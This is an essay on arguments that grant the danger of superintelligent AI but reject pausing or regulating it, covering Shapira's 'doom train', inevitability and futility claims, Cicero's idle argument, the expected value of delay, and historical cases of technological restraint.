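# Accepting the Danger of AI but Rejecting Action: Futility, Inevitability and "Someone Else Will Build It"

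## What the doom train is, and the stops that come after the danger is granted

Some people accept that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity, but still reject attempts to stop or slow its development. Some expect the technology to arrive whatever anyone decides. Others say that a company or country that held back would only leave the work to someone else, or would lose a race it needs to win. Still others think a law or a pause would make the danger worse. A person can hold any of these views and agree with the most pessimistic forecasts about AI, because the views concern what people should do about the danger.

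The better-known objections concern the danger itself. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, sorts them by picturing the case for AI catastrophe as a railway line, the "doom train". Each stop is a claim that would let a passenger get off if it were true, such as that powerful AI is a long way off or that very intelligent machines will turn out to be kind. Anyone who finds none of the claims convincing rides to the last station, the conclusion that catastrophe is likely. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, Shapira conceded in July 2025 that the train is really a lattice of arguments, and that most people he meets raise their objections in no particular order.

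### Superintelligence, misalignment and P(doom)

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Shapira prefers to avoid disputes about what intelligence is and talk about steering outcomes, which means working back from a desired result to the actions that will bring it about. Chess programs already do this better than any person, but only in chess. Shapira argued in *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, a discussion hosted by the journalist Claire Berlinski, that nothing about the human brain suggests it is the upper limit of this ability in the wider world.

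A misaligned AI system has goals that differ from those its makers or users want it to have. A misaligned superintelligence would be able to overpower people and would have a reason to do so. Shapira, in *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, divides the case for doom in the same way, into whether AI could doom humanity and whether it would.

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that this happens. People who quote the same figure may mean different things by it. Shapira asks his guests to think of doom roughly as "permanently extinguishing the future of humanity", which can include outcomes where some people survive but have no say in what happens to them. Others count only literal extinction, which tends to make their figures lower.

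### The eleven stops

Shapira's short list has eleven stops. In July 2025, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira went through them with Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University who had published his own answers to the list in June. The table gives each claim, what it disputes, and the probability Robins gave it in the conversation. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do any intellectual job a person can do, and ASI is artificial superintelligence. "Superalignment" is the task of giving a superintelligence the goals its makers intend.

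| Claim | What it disputes | Robins |
|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon | How near the danger is | 15% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | How capable AI can become | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | Whether software can do physical harm | 1% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | Whether a very capable AI would do harm | 30% |
| We have a safe AI development process | Whether people would catch a dangerous system in time | 20% |
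| AI capabilities will rise at a manageable pace | Whether people would have time to react | 20% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | Whether AI would seek control | 25% |
| Superalignment is a tractable problem | Whether researchers will fail to align it | 20% |
| Once we solve superalignment, we'll enjoy peace | Whether danger remains after that | 80% |
| Unaligned ASI will spare us | Whether a misaligned system would be fatal | 1% |
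| AI doomerism is bad epistemology | The reasoning behind the forecast | no figure |

If true, each of the first ten claims would make the danger smaller or more distant, or remove it. The last is a complaint about how people arrive at such forecasts. None of the claims is about what anyone should do.

The stop about a safe development process comes closest. Robins took it to mean that if a misaligned AGI appeared, people would stop it in time. Shapira suggested that a very light process might qualify, such as letting companies do what they like, watching for systems getting out of hand, and ordering a shutdown if they do. This stop therefore involves government action, but only as a prediction that somebody will give the order and that it will work. A passenger who gets off here thinks the danger is under control and doesn't think the order would be pointless.

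Robins's answers on the doom train came to a P(doom) of about 38 percent. He had cut this to 3 percent on the grounds that earlier prophecies of doom had failed, that skilled forecasters expected no catastrophe, and that people inside AI companies and governments seemed unconcerned. Under questioning, he raised it to 8 percent. Shapira himself cautioned against treating the stops as independent events and multiplying their probabilities. The two discussed policy only after they had finished with the stops, and they talked about measures that would make sense at any P(doom).

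Another version of the doom train, from a June 2025 episode, has 83 stops. A year later, in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, Shapira defended a version with three claims: that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that people will fail to align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would lead to a lethal equilibrium. All three are again about the danger.

Shapira's own estimate does leave one place where human decisions affect the result. He puts P(doom) at 50 percent, a figure he still gave in 2026 in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*. When the hosts of *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!* asked about the other half, he said that most of it consisted of futures in which people pause AI or superintelligence otherwise fails to appear. If he knew that superintelligence would exist, he would go up to something like 75 percent, so persuading him that it was inevitable would raise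 his estimate of the danger by half. Assuming that only superintelligence can bring about the doom he has in mind, the two figures imply a chance of about two in three that someone builds it (0.50 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.67). About 33 of his 50 points of survival then come from superintelligence never being built, and about 17 from humanity living through it, though he gave the underlying figures off the cuff and they are rough.

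### From a danger to a reason for acting

Suppose a passenger has reached the last station and agrees that P(doom) is high. Nothing follows yet about what to do. A serious danger gives people a reason to act only if some further things are also true, and it helps to write the argument out:

1. The danger is serious.
2. Some available action would lower it.
3. That action would not cause equal or greater harm.
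4. The people addressed have reason to take part even if others may not.

If all four premises hold, those people have reason to take part. The action could be an international treaty, a national law, a pause that several companies agree on, or one engineer's refusal to work on a project. The premises can hold for one of these and fail for another.

Premise 2 concerns an action's counterfactual effect, meaning the difference between what happens if an agent acts and what would have happened otherwise. The premise is that *D′*, the probability of catastrophe with the action, is smaller than *D*, the probability without it. Assessing premise 3 requires weighing the gain, *D* − *D′*, against all the action's other effects, including delayed medicines and any new risks.

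Premise 4 is needed because an action can be worthwhile for a group but pointless for each member acting alone. Suppose there are five leading companies and the danger is 50 percent, which a joint halt would reduce to 30 percent. If only one company halts and the other four hire its staff and take over its customers, the danger may stay at 50 percent. The joint halt satisfies the first three premises, but those premises give no single company a reason to halt first.

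All eleven stops in the table belong to premise 1. Someone who gets off at any of them denies either that the danger is serious or that anyone has good grounds for saying so. Shapira says less about the later premises, but people get off there too.

### The final stops

A final stop is where someone accepts the danger but rejects action. (Shapira uses "final stops" for the last few objections to the danger itself, such as the view he attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that alignment is hard but people will manage it anyway.) Someone who gets off this late may have a different kind of disagreement from someone who gets off at the start. It seems clear that such people exist. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) points to four people who say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk but appear to give in to arms race pressures.

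Two of the final stops deny premise 2, that some available action would lower the danger. The inevitability claim is that someone will build superintelligence whatever anyone now decides. A commenter on *An easy coordination problem?* comes close to this claim, writing, "I don't think a pause will happen". But this is only a forecast that there will be no pause, which could be true even if people were able to pause.

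The futility claim is that no available action would change the outcome enough to be worth taking. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* accepts the premises of the case for risk for the sake of argument and concludes that the campaign to slow or halt AI "cannot possibly work". That conclusion covers regulation and pauses, not every possible action. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* reports a blunter version among the objections it lists: slowing AI is futile because "you'll probably just die a few years later". Anyone who makes this objection grants that slowing AI would gain a few years. They must also think that a few more years of life for everyone are not worth the effort, which is a value judgement that the word "futile" tends to hide.

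People who make the backfire claim deny premise 3, because they think regulating or pausing AI would increase the danger it is meant to reduce. AI Impacts also records this view, as the opinion that fast progress is better for safety. The claim conflicts with premise 2 too, since an action that increases the danger does not reduce it. It belongs under premise 3 because someone who thinks a treaty would do harm has a reason to campaign against it, while someone who thinks it would be useless has a reason to do nothing.

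Premise 3 can also fail because of a different harm. Roko Mijic, a longtime member of the community around the online forum LessWrong, took roughly this view on *Doom Debates* in March 2025. He expects the chaos and fighting around building superintelligence to pose a high existential risk in the near term, but he thinks humanity's course without AI is even more dangerous.

The remaining two stops depend on premise 4, the reason to take part even if others may not. In the replacement argument, a person says that abstaining changes nothing because someone else would do the same thing in their place, and often adds that the replacement would be worse. In the discussion of *An easy coordination problem?*, a commenter imagines how this might look from inside the AI company Anthropic. The commenter suggests that if Anthropic were nearly certain that a superintelligence built by its rival xAI would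 be misaligned, it would feel bound to control xAI or at least outcompete it, even at a 50 percent risk that its own system was misaligned. On those figures, Anthropic's entry would halve the danger, provided that xAI would otherwise have built a superintelligence. The commenter offers no evidence that anyone at Anthropic reasons this way.

The race argument is that a company or state must build fast because a rival will. At Berlinski's discussion, one participant agreed with Shapira that people could not control a superintelligence, and proposed befriending such systems as they emerge. Berlinski said she would not wager humanity on that. He replied that it was no wager, since "we're not gonna slow down because the Chinese aren't". She rightly called this a separate point, because what China does has no bearing on whether befriending a superintelligence would work.

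People often make the race and replacement arguments together, but either can be made without the other. An engineer who expects a colleague to take over her work if she quits may have no rival to beat. A government may fear falling behind without believing that anyone else would do exactly the work it declined. Both can accept that a joint halt would make everyone safer, and so accept the first three premises when they are applied to a halt that includes everyone.

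### People who prefer a different remedy

Many people who oppose a pause have some other action in mind, so they are not at a final stop. Emad Mostaque, the former head of the image-generation company Stability AI, said on Shapira's *Doom Debates* that his P(doom) was 50 percent, and presented his new company, Intelligent Internet, as a force against doom. He accepts that some available action would lower the danger and is taking it, though one can doubt that a startup is equal to the task.

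The same goes for researchers who work on technical safety. Robins gave superalignment a one in five chance. Someone with that estimate could reasonably spend a career on the problem while thinking a treaty hopeless, and would disagree with supporters of a treaty about where effort does the most good. These researchers have reached a final stop only if they reject the proposed actions and have no alternative.

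A proposal to build superintelligence first, and more carefully than a rival would, is hard to classify. The company in the commenter's example could describe its work as a safety measure or as a race it had no choice but to enter. The classification depends on whether the company's entry replaces a more dangerous project. If it does, it is a remedy, though a risky one, but if it only adds another competitor and makes the others hurry, it increases the danger.

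## "It will be built anyway": inevitability and the step to futility

People who accept the danger of AI but see no point in opposing it often call superintelligence inevitable. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told *The New York Times* in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", knowingly echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Some interpretations of such a remark are probably true but give no reason for inaction, and the one that would give a reason is much harder to defend.

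### Four claims under one word

The mildest inevitability claim is that people will build superintelligence some day. In *On Inevitability* (2026), the writer Fernando Borretti objects that "inevitable" then covers the entire future of humanity, in which almost anything will happen, including human extinction. The claim therefore implies nothing about the present decade. Borretti compares people who conclude that we might as well build it now to someone who knows he will die eventually and asks why he shouldn't die today.

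A forecast with a date is more useful because people can eventually check whether it was right. Borretti suggests writing "n-inevitable" for something certain to happen within *n* years. A person might then call AGI 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable, though Borretti thinks both claims are false.

People also use the word "inevitable" for how superintelligence will arrive. They may expect fully autonomous agents instead of tools that assist human workers, or a system that a company builds in a hurry, or one that arrives before anybody knows how to control it. For anyone worried about catastrophe, how superintelligence arrives may matter more than when.

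Finally, there is the inevitability claim proper, that someone will build superintelligence whatever anyone now decides. A little notation shows how it differs from the rest. Let *B* stand for someone building superintelligence. A person who says it will come some day, or by 2036, or in the form of autonomous agents, is putting a high number on P(*B*), with *B* described more or less closely. The inevitability claim compares two numbers:

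P(*B* if people act) = P(*B* if they do not), for every action open to them.

A P(*B*) of 99 percent doesn't imply this equality. The figure may be that high only because the forecaster expects nobody to act.

Even if nothing people did could change the probability that superintelligence gets built, only attempts to prevent it altogether would be futile. For all action to be futile, the probability of catastrophe would also have to stay the same no matter what people do about when superintelligence arrives, who builds it and how carefully, which is a lot to believe. Borretti complains that most people in AI safety take superintelligence for granted and scramble to make it safe in time. Those people think it is inevitable and still work hard to reduce the danger.

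### Why the course of technology can look fixed

The best evidence that technology follows a fixed course is that inventors keep inventing the same things at about the same time. "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 article by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, listed discoveries that two or more people had made independently. If inventions depended on rare flashes of genius, such coincidences ought to be uncommon. Ogburn (1923), in *Social change with respect to culture and original nature*, explained them by the stock of knowledge and tools that a society already has. Each invention adds to the stock, and a larger stock leads to more frequent inventions, so growth resembles compound interest. On this account, the individual inventor matters less than the materials already available. Ogburn also recognized that some things slow the process, such as the difficulty of spreading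 new ideas.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the strongest recent case for inevitability in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize to automate the whole economy. They describe technology as a tree that people discover rather than design, with each technology depending on earlier ones. Their evidence includes inventions that different people made at almost the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design.

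Isolated societies seem to converge as well. When the Spanish met the Aztecs in 1519, the two civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, street grids and a tax bureaucracy. In a more recent case, Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

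The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most careful version of this general idea in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His "technological completion conjecture" is that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, because neglect is rarely permanent. If governments stop funding one line of research but science in general continues, better instruments and theory will make the neglected work easier every decade. Eventually a tiny effort will be enough to finish it, or someone will reach the same capability by another route.

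The "if" at the start of the conjecture excludes a civilisation that collapses or gives up research for good. Bostrom also describes two ways in which the conjecture could be false even while research continues. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort reaches it, or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed. He adds that even if the conjecture is true, the order in which technologies arrive, the laws in force when they do, and chance events could change the results, and obtaining a capability doesn't mean that anyone will use it. He remarks that it may be hard to predict where a traveller will be an hour into her journey and easy to predict where she will be after five. The conjecture is the second kind of prediction, about where research ends up if it continues.

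Scientists and their advocates often use something like the completion conjecture as an argument about policy, however. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom imagines a policymaker who wants to cut funding for a field because of its long-term risks. He predicts that researchers will tell her that if a technology is feasible, somebody will develop it, and that the more power it promises, the more certain this is. He appears to reject this argument. The completion conjecture doesn't support it, since a policymaker may care very much whether a capability arrives in ten years or in sixty.

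Neither the coincidences nor the conjecture explains what would hold societies to one course, but competition might. According to military-economic adaptationism, states and firms that adopt a more powerful technology outgrow or defeat those that do not, so over time the survivors are the ones that adopted it, even if nobody wanted or planned this. The theory fits the fact that people who study a single invention find choices and accidents everywhere, while people who study several centuries of technology see a direction. Competition may leave societies a lot of room to choose in the short run but much less in the long run.

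Barnett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that because machines can in principle do any task, AI will raise productivity almost everywhere, and a nation that refuses it will quickly fall behind. They conclude that civilisation's future is, to a first approximation, already fixed. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers will slow the water but not keep it from reaching the valley floor.

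### How much room there is

If Bell had given up in 1875, Gray would have had a telephone at almost the same time. But this shows only what happens when one inventor drops out and the others carry on. It doesn't show what would have happened if every country with a telegraph industry had made the work illegal, which is the kind of intervention a treaty on superintelligence would be. The lists also include only things that somebody invented, usually more than once, so they can't show how many inventions people could have made but never did.

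Some societies left evidence of technologies they did not adopt. Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replied to Mechanize with *Technocalvinism*, an essay that names Mechanize's outlook after John Calvin's doctrine of predestination. One of his examples is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions on which civilisations converge. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but built no carts and used no potter's wheel, even though the Maya had raised, paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push handcarts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas, who had llamas, loaded cargo on the animals' backs. He also cites Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years.

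Matthijs Maas, a researcher who collects cases like these, argues in *No True Scotland* that they should convince us technology has more viable paths than we would naively assume. He also questions whether examples from premodern societies have much bearing on the modern world. This doubt is serious because a Maya city without carts did not have to compete with one that had them, whereas a company that ignores a useful technique today may lose its customers within the year.

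A defender of Mechanize can also reply that Mexico did eventually adopt the wheel. Drago calls this move unfalsifiable because, with no time limit, no delay could count against the claim. It might be fairer to say that the defender has gone back to the mildest meaning of "inevitable", which is only that people would adopt the wheel some day. Its eventual adoption did not help the many generations who carried their goods on foot until then.

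Barnett and colleagues concede most of what someone who wants to slow AI would need. They write that delaying a transformative technology or regulating its use "may be possible", and are certain only that nobody can forgo it altogether. They limit this claim to technologies that bring quick and overwhelming advantages, which excludes nuclear power, because it has substitutes, and human cloning, because its benefits would take decades to appear. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago finds this as odd as Calvin preaching to people whose salvation God had already decided. The invitation makes sense if full automation is inevitable but its timing is not fixed. But if a few more engineers can bring it closer, then having fewer engineers can delay it, as can having less money, fewer chips or fewer permits.

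Mechanize's founders want to hurry because they expect cures, abundance and longer lives, so they are not an example of accepting the danger but rejecting action. Someone who shares their view of history but expects superintelligence to be lethal can't draw the same conclusion, because each year of delay would give that person another year to live.

The danger of AI also bears on whether competition makes it inevitable, because competition selects technologies that benefit whoever adopts them. In her essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace considers the case where AI would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else. Engineers could build countless machines that nobody builds because they would be useless or disgusting, and she thinks a superintelligence that its makers could not control belongs among them. No deep economic force pulls people to build something that leaves them worse off.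 Borretti similarly argues that a superintelligence might make the economy grow explosively, but that people would probably not share in the proceeds.

Grace identifies a weakness in this argument. The people in charge may be wrong about the danger, or may profit years before the disaster, and in either case the incentive is real enough to them. That seems to describe the AI industry well. Beliefs about risk therefore partly drive the competition, and those beliefs can change faster than the physical limits of computing.

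### Pressure has a size

Grace suspects that much pessimism about AI comes from people habitually treating any force greater than zero as unlimited. If nobody can stall AI forever, they count any delay as no time at all. If a regulation would miss some dangerous projects, they call it worthless. If there is commercial pressure to build AI, they consider it irresistible. She thinks real quantities are usually finite, but adds that her diagnosis may well be unfair to the people she has in mind.

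Her best evidence that economic forces can be weak is penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious, well-resourced attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Around 1930, bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. It's hard to think of a product with a larger market, and no government or movement was trying to hold it back. The eleven-year delay counts against the general rule that a valuable technology is built as soon as its ingredients are ready. It doesn't show that AI will be slow, because investors have plainly noticed AI.

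Borretti thinks remarkably few people would have to stop working on AI to halt its development. By his count there are in effect two frontier companies, both in the same city, and each must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance the frontier slightly. The researchers who can do the work are so scarce that they move among the same few firms, and the firms have adopted each new training method at about the same time. He doubts that something so centralised could be inevitable.

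Two is too low, since Google's models compete with the leaders and Chinese developers are only months behind, but the basic observation still holds. Governments can inspect and license a technology that needs vast data centres and a small pool of experts, which they could not do with an algorithm that a lone genius could run on a laptop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn about the danger, expects this advantage to fade. In remarks that Grace quotes, he estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He says that restraint by all the powerful actors would delay the deadline but not remove it, unless progress in both hardware and software came to a severe halt worldwide. This is a better argument for inevitability than the history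 of the telephone, because it describes what happens after people act. But its conclusion is that restraint gains time, and that a lasting halt would have to cover chips and algorithms as well as the leading laboratories.

The philosopher Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, notes that AI companies profit from adoption and so have an interest in everyone thinking it inevitable. Governments may find the idea convenient too, and the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes it as an excuse for them not to act. These interests don't make the claim false, and Yudkowsky, who has nothing to sell, is more pessimistic than most of the people selling AI.

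### The idle argument

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the forecast is right and people will build superintelligence. Philosophers have examined the step from "it will happen" to "why bother" for more than two thousand years. Cicero, in *De Fato* ("On Fate"), which he wrote soon after the murder of Julius Caesar, reports that Greek philosophers called it the idle argument, because anyone who obeyed it would live a life of complete inaction. His example is a sick man wondering whether to send for a doctor:

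1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero adds that the argument doesn't need fate. One can replace "it is fated that you will recover" with "it has always been true that you will recover" without changing the rest of the argument. This version is easy to apply to AI. Either people will build superintelligence or they will not, and one of these has always been true, so there is no point in campaigning for a treaty.

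The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument. He distinguished simple facts from complex ones. It may be a simple fact that Socrates will die on a certain day, whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, that fact is complex, because the birth depends on Laius sleeping with a woman, and fate must have arranged both. Chrysippus had a word for events fated together, which Cicero's translator renders as "condestinate". Recovery may be condestinate with calling the doctor, so a man can be fated to recover and still owe his life to the doctor, which makes the first premise false.

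The premise sounds plausible because "if" has two uses. In elementary logic, "if you do not call a doctor, you will recover" is true whenever you recover, whether or not you called. But a patient deciding whether to call needs to know what *would* happen if he did not, and the fact that he recovers doesn't tell him that.

Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, thought this whole line of argument carelessly constructed and preferred to attack fate directly. He argued that if everything happens through earlier causes, then everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. His argument raises a question that Chrysippus's reply doesn't address, which is whether calling the doctor is really up to the patient if fate has settled that too, but neither philosopher gives the patient a reason to do without a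 doctor. Philosophers still argue about whether such choices are up to us, and about the idle argument itself, as *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) records.

### Forecasts that already include what people will do

Modern forecasts deal in probabilities instead of fate, but people can misuse them in the same way. A forecast about AI is nearly always a complex fact in Chrysippus's sense, because it rests on assumptions about what governments, companies and campaigners are going to do. With *p* for the chance that countries agree on a working treaty, the overall probability is an average of two others:

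P(*B*) = *p* × P(*B* with a treaty) + (1 − *p*) × P(*B* without one).

A hypothetical forecaster gives a treaty a 10 percent chance. She thinks superintelligence would have a 20 percent chance of arriving within fifteen years under a treaty and a 95 percent chance without one. Her overall forecast is 0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 95, or 87.5 percent. It is high because she doubts that there will be a treaty, but she thinks a treaty would lower the chance of superintelligence by then by 75 percentage points. Each point that campaigners add to the chance of a treaty therefore lowers her overall forecast by three quarters of a point. A reader who sees only the 87.5 percent may miss this and decide that nothing can stop superintelligence.

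This treats the treaty as the cause of the difference, which a careful forecaster would have to check. Countries might sign only if superintelligence was turning out to be difficult to build anyway, and then the treaty would explain less of the difference.

A forecast that there will be no AI pause is circular as advice to people who could help bring one about, because it assumes their inaction and is then used as a reason for it. If enough of them accept the forecast, they help make it true. The same mistake can be made with an optimistic forecast. Shapira gives humanity a 50 percent chance of survival, but much of that comes from futures in which people pause AI. Someone who took comfort from that figure and decided not to support a pause would be relying on other people to bring one about.

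One campaigner among millions can't decide how everyone else behaves, so she can reasonably treat the 10 percent chance of a treaty as almost fixed. She may increase that chance only very slightly, but she still needs to know by how much and what the increase is worth.

### What a small chance is worth

In its careful form the futility claim is about amounts, so rough arithmetic helps. The figures in both of the following illustrations are invented.

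Suppose a campaign has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, and success would lower the risk of human extinction by 10 percentage points. Its expected effect is to lower the risk by 0.01 × 10, or 0.1 of a percentage point. With about 8 billion people alive, that amounts to 8 million expected lives saved, not counting anyone born later. "Expected" means averaged over many such gambles. In 99 cases out of 100, the campaign would achieve nothing and the people who predicted failure would be right. If 10,000 people worked on the campaign, the average would be 800 expected lives saved per person.

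The weak point is the 1 percent, which nobody can measure. If the chance of success were one in a million, the whole campaign would save 800 expected lives, and those 10,000 people could very likely do more good elsewhere. If the chance of success were 1 percent but the campaign were equally likely to raise the risk by 10 points, the expected gain would be zero. So the calculation doesn't prove that campaigning is worthwhile, but it does mean that "it will almost certainly fail" is an incomplete argument when the stakes are this large. A person who thinks the effort is futile needs some estimate of how small the chance is.

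### What a delay is worth

The other illustration assumes that superintelligence will be built. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if someone builds it now, and each year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point because researchers learn more about controlling such systems and governments get better at supervising them. If someone builds it after a five-year delay, the risk is 15 percent. The people who said it would be built anyway were right, but the delay still reduced the risk by a quarter. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, that reduction saves 400 million lives in expectation.

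Grace thinks it quite plausible that a delay of a couple of years would matter a lot. Each year of delay contains eight billion person-years of human activity, so only a tiny part of it has to go into something useful. Relations between countries change often, and a government that will not negotiate this year may be willing to in three years. Public opinion can move faster still, as it did in February 2020 when people realised what the coronavirus was. Grace also doubts that a year or two is the right scale for a delay, since regulation and public distaste have often held things up for much longer.

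A short delay can also lead to a longer one. If legislators adopt a one-year pause and each year have an 80 percent chance of renewing it, the pause lasts five years on average (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5). The 80 percent is invented too, but people who dismiss a pause because it would last only a year are usually assuming that the chance of renewal is close to zero.

The fair reply is that delay is worthless if nobody does anything useful with the time. The illustration simply assumed a gain of one point a year. Call this rate *r*, so that the risk after *t* years is 20 − *rt*. If *r* is zero, five years of waiting leave the risk at 20 percent. (Even then, catastrophe would come five years later in the one future in five where it comes at all, which is worth an average of one extra year of life per person, before subtracting the cost of delayed medicines and other benefits.)

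There are decent reasons to think *r* might be low. Safety researchers may learn little until they have systems close to the dangerous ones. A year gained early would then be worth much less than one gained at the end, and the best plan might be to develop AI almost to the point of danger and then stop. Chips and money could also accumulate during a pause and let developers make up the lost time afterwards. Grace lists considerations like these and concludes that they could basically all go either way.

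Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about the technical work. He thinks that even with unlimited time, the task would be terrifically dangerous if researchers had to get the first critical attempt right. If he is right, more years of technical work will not raise *r* to anywhere near one point a year. The time would have to be used for something else, such as setting up controls on chips that make a longer halt possible.

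What a delay achieves depends partly on how it is designed. A pause with a fixed end date can expire with nothing accomplished. Slowing down AI, as Grace uses the term, can also mean that researchers halt a category of work until they can be highly confident that it is safe. If they never reach that confidence, the halt becomes permanent, and Grace accepts that outcome for systems that turn out to be intrinsically unsafe.

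## Technologies that were held back, and what they show

People who think AI is unstoppable often add that no society has ever turned down a useful or powerful technology. Researchers on two projects have searched history for exceptions.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses the stricter definition. A case counts only if someone gave up a technology they might have expected to gain a lot from, because of concerns that would not directly affect them, such as harm to other people. A company that drops a product because it would lose money doesn't qualify. The project finds candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then studies the promising ones. This is a sensible way to find exceptions, but it can't show how common they are.

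AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated, with rough estimates of what people gave up. Geoengineering, which here means reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but scientists and environmental groups have opposed even preliminary experiments. Some countries have rejected or obstructed nuclear power, losing an estimated $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Challenge trials test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. Forgoing these trials during the COVID-19 pandemic led to the loss of at least $1 trillion and 100,000 lives, by the group's estimate.

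These sums may overstate the temptation, mainly because it's unclear who could have collected the money, according to *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023). Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which electricity companies can't charge for, and Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months earlier. The real temptation could have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

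Matthijs Maas's survey is much broader, with about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need a lot more investigation. As he explains in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), they include technologies that nobody tried to stop. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Like the slow start of penicillin, these cases don't show whether people can stop a technology on purpose. Maas thinks only a few of his cases reflect real concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure.

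### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA joined together from different organisms. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) describes the letter as a first in the history of science. Berg's group worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that can live in the human gut. The experiments had not hurt anyone, and nobody knew whether they would.

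The pause lasted about seven months, with no well-known breach. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that demanded stronger containment for riskier experiments and kept a few off limits. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

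The scientists gave up little more than time, as their field had no products yet. They also belonged to a small community funded largely by public grants, so colleagues and funders could enforce the pause without a new law. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, about as long as the scientists had. The laboratories by then had investors, customers and rivals, and no leading developer stopped.

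### Human cloning and gene-edited babies

After Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many people expected a cloned human to follow. According to Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability*, the magazine *WIRED* spent the next five years arguing that human cloning was the future and that everyone should get used to it. Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote there that fear of clones was a form of racism.

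Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, though The Guardian pointed out in 2025 that it had been technically possible for more than a decade. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, but no binding global treaty does, and enforcement depends largely on medical regulators and on doctors, who would lose their careers if they took part. The danger to the child was clear from the start, since Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts. The benefits would have gone mainly to the few people who could not otherwise have a genetically related child.

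The taboo on editing the DNA of embryos, which changes what their descendants inherit, has been broken once. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. Katja Grace, in her essay for AI Impacts, finds it notable that countries have barely pursued genetic changes to humans, even though they have no explicit agreement and such changes might make them more competitive.

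He Jiankui's experiment shows how easily one determined person can break a norm when the work needs only an ordinary laboratory. Nobody who could have stopped him did so before the births. The authorities could still punish him afterwards and discourage imitators, because the harm was limited to three children. If someone broke a ban on superintelligence and lost control of the result, there might be no authorities left to respond.

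### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them, but it gave nobody the power to inspect.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people, did much of the work. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The United States had given up its biological weapons while its main rival built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

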